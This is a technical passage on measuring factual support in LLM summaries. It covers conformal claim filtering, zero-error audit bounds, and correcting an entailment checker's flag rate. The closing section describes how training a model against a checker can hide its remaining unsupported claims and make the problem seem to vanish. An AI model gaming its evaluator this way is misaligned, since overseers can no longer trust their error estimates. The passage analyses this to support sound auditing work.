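1. Collect a set of example tasks and have the model write a response to each.
2. Split the responses into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
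3. Have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. For each response, find the lowest cutoff that removes every unsupported claim.
5. Sort these cutoffs and choose one high enough to cover the desired share of cases.
6. In new responses, delete every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff.

Suppose the four claims about the bridge score 0.95 (opening year), 0.90 (repair cost), 0.70 (length) and 0.30 (early finish). The cutoff for this summary must be just above 0.70 to remove both unsupported claims and keep the other two.

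With *n* examples and an allowed failure rate *α*, the method picks the cutoff at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For 19 examples and a failure rate of 10%, that is the 18th lowest. A new summary has its own unknown cutoff, which is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the 19 known ones. It falls at or below the 18th in 18 cases out of 20, so

*P*(every remaining claim has support) ≥ 1 − *α* = 90%

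The proof assumes that the new case and the examples are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they are random draws from the same pool. It makes no assumptions about how the model works or how good the scores are. When the scores are poor, the method meets the guarantee by deleting more.

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were entirely correct. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. The researchers repeatedly split 50 examples at random, using half to set the cutoff and half to test it. The results matched the target on average, but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so a user with one small set could fall short of the target.

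The guarantee is also an average over documents. Suppose 80% of a hospital's files are routine and 20% are complicated. A 90% guarantee would hold if all the summaries of routine files were fully supported but only half the summaries of complicated files were.

"Supported" means whatever the annotators took it to mean. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google searches, because GPT-4 had answered without documents, and counted subjective statements as acceptable. Under that rule, the bridge's length would count as correct, and the filter would be right to keep it. To enforce a source-only instruction, annotators must check each claim against the permitted sources alone. Even then, the labels don't record where the model got a claim, so the guarantee is the same whether the model read 1937 in the sources or recalled it from training.

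In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that were given documents. One task, writing biographies from Wikipedia pages, is close to summarization. Stricter targets often made the filter remove everything. An empty response counts as fully correct, so the guarantee can hold while the system produces nothing useful. It would also hold if the filter removed a true warning from a medical summary.

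The guarantee failed when new cases differed from the calibration examples. When Chen and colleagues set the cutoff using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's output, the share of fully correct responses could fall below the target, especially at strict levels. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also made that share drop sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration examples restored the guarantee but left many more responses empty.

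Small entailment models scored the claims as well as or better than large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But according to *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies conformal methods to retrieved evidence, a stricter threshold alone can't make up for an unreliable scorer, and a shift in the data requires recalibration.

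### How much does a clean sample prove?

An auditor can also leave the summaries as they are and estimate how many claims lack support. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

An auditor who checks 300 claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of claims are unsupported. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims with no errors. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

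The calculation assumes that the annotators miss nothing and that the claims are independent draws. If annotators catch only 80% of unsupported claims, the limit becomes about 1.2%. Taking all 300 claims from 15 summaries can raise the limit much more, because errors may cluster. In the extreme case, where each summary's claims are either all supported or all unsupported, the audit has only 15 independent observations and rules out only rates above 18%. Taking one claim from each of 300 summaries is safer.

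If errors are independent, a 1% limit on the error rate per claim still allows errors in up to 18% of 20-claim summaries. To show that fewer than 1% of summaries contain an error, the auditor has to check about 300 whole summaries and find no errors.

The same arithmetic works for edited-source tests. If a model followed the edit in all 300 randomly chosen cases, it probably keeps its remembered value less than 1% of the time when a source contradicts it. The test doesn't cover cases where the source and the remembered value agree.

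### Correcting a checker's count

People can't label every claim, so an auditor may want to use an entailment checker's flags instead. The raw count is misleading. The commercial checkers discussed earlier accept 89% of supported claims and catch 67% of unsupported ones. If 5% of claims are unsupported, such a checker flags

0.67 × 5% + 0.11 × 95% = 13.8%

of all claims. The auditor sees the 13.8% and needs to work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses, it is

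true rate = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

where *f* is the share of claims flagged, *a* the share of supported claims wrongly flagged and *c* the share of unsupported claims caught. Here it gives (13.8 − 11) / (67 − 11) = 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models that act as judges. But the correction's result depends heavily on the checker's error rates, which are estimates. The table varies those error rates while keeping the flag rate at 13.8%.

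| Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 67% | 5.0% |
| 89% | 57% | 6.1% |
| 89% | 77% | 4.2% |
| 91% | 67% | 8.3% |
| 87% | 67% | 1.5% |
| 86% | 67% | Below zero |

A ten-point error in the catch rate changes the answer by about one point, but a two-point error in the false-alarm rate changes it by more than three, because most flags are false alarms when few claims are unsupported. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak, because *c* − *a* is then small.

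Impossible results occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the checker's error rates was estimated from three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. When it calculates the margin of error, it also randomly varies the checker's error rates along with the sampled papers, because the margin would otherwise be too narrow.

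Estimating the false-alarm rate to within two points takes human labels on about 940 supported claims. An auditor who had labeled that many random claims could count the unsupported ones and estimate the 5% unsupported rate to within about 1.4 points. The correction would be less precise, with a margin of more than three points either way. It saves work only if the auditor can reuse the error rates for other models or documents.

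*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human count and adjusts it according to whether the checker flags a larger share of claims in the full collection than in the labeled sample. The checker can't do much harm this way, but a weak one doesn't help much either. With the error rates above, even running the checker on an unlimited number of claims would reduce the human labels needed by only about an eighth.

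A flag rate near zero may mean that the checker misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives a rough illustration for a checker that misses most defects in customer-service conversations. If the checker flagged defects in 10% of cases and never raised a false alarm, the true defect rate would be 29% to 56%.

### When the model or the documents change

A checker's error rates stop being valid when developers train a model to satisfy that checker. Suppose training removes every unsupported claim that the checker in the example would catch and leaves the rest. About 1.7% of claims are still unsupported. The checker catches none of these, but it still wrongly flags 10.8% of all claims. An auditor who corrected for the old error rates would get a rate of unsupported claims just below zero and conclude that the problem had disappeared.

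Real training would be less tidy, and it could teach the model new errors that the checker misses. Gao and colleagues saw a mild version of the effect without training. When they chose answers by a checker's score, that score rose more than human ratings did. Chen and colleagues' plausible false claims are a harsher test, because the researchers kept only those that a language model accepted as something it might have written.

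A conformal cutoff can also lose its guarantee, because training against the scorer can raise the scores of unsupported claims. Labeling a fresh set of the new model's summaries restores the guarantee, but the filter may then have to delete much more. A random human audit doesn't depend on the checker, but it also needs new summaries after each change to the model.

New kinds of documents can also cause errors in the other direction. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 15% of supported claims about contracts, compared with 11% for news. If 5% of all claims about contracts are unsupported, the checker flags 17.6% of the total, and the correction based on news turns this into an estimate of 11.8%. Only labels for claims about contracts would show that the summaries hadn't become less reliable.
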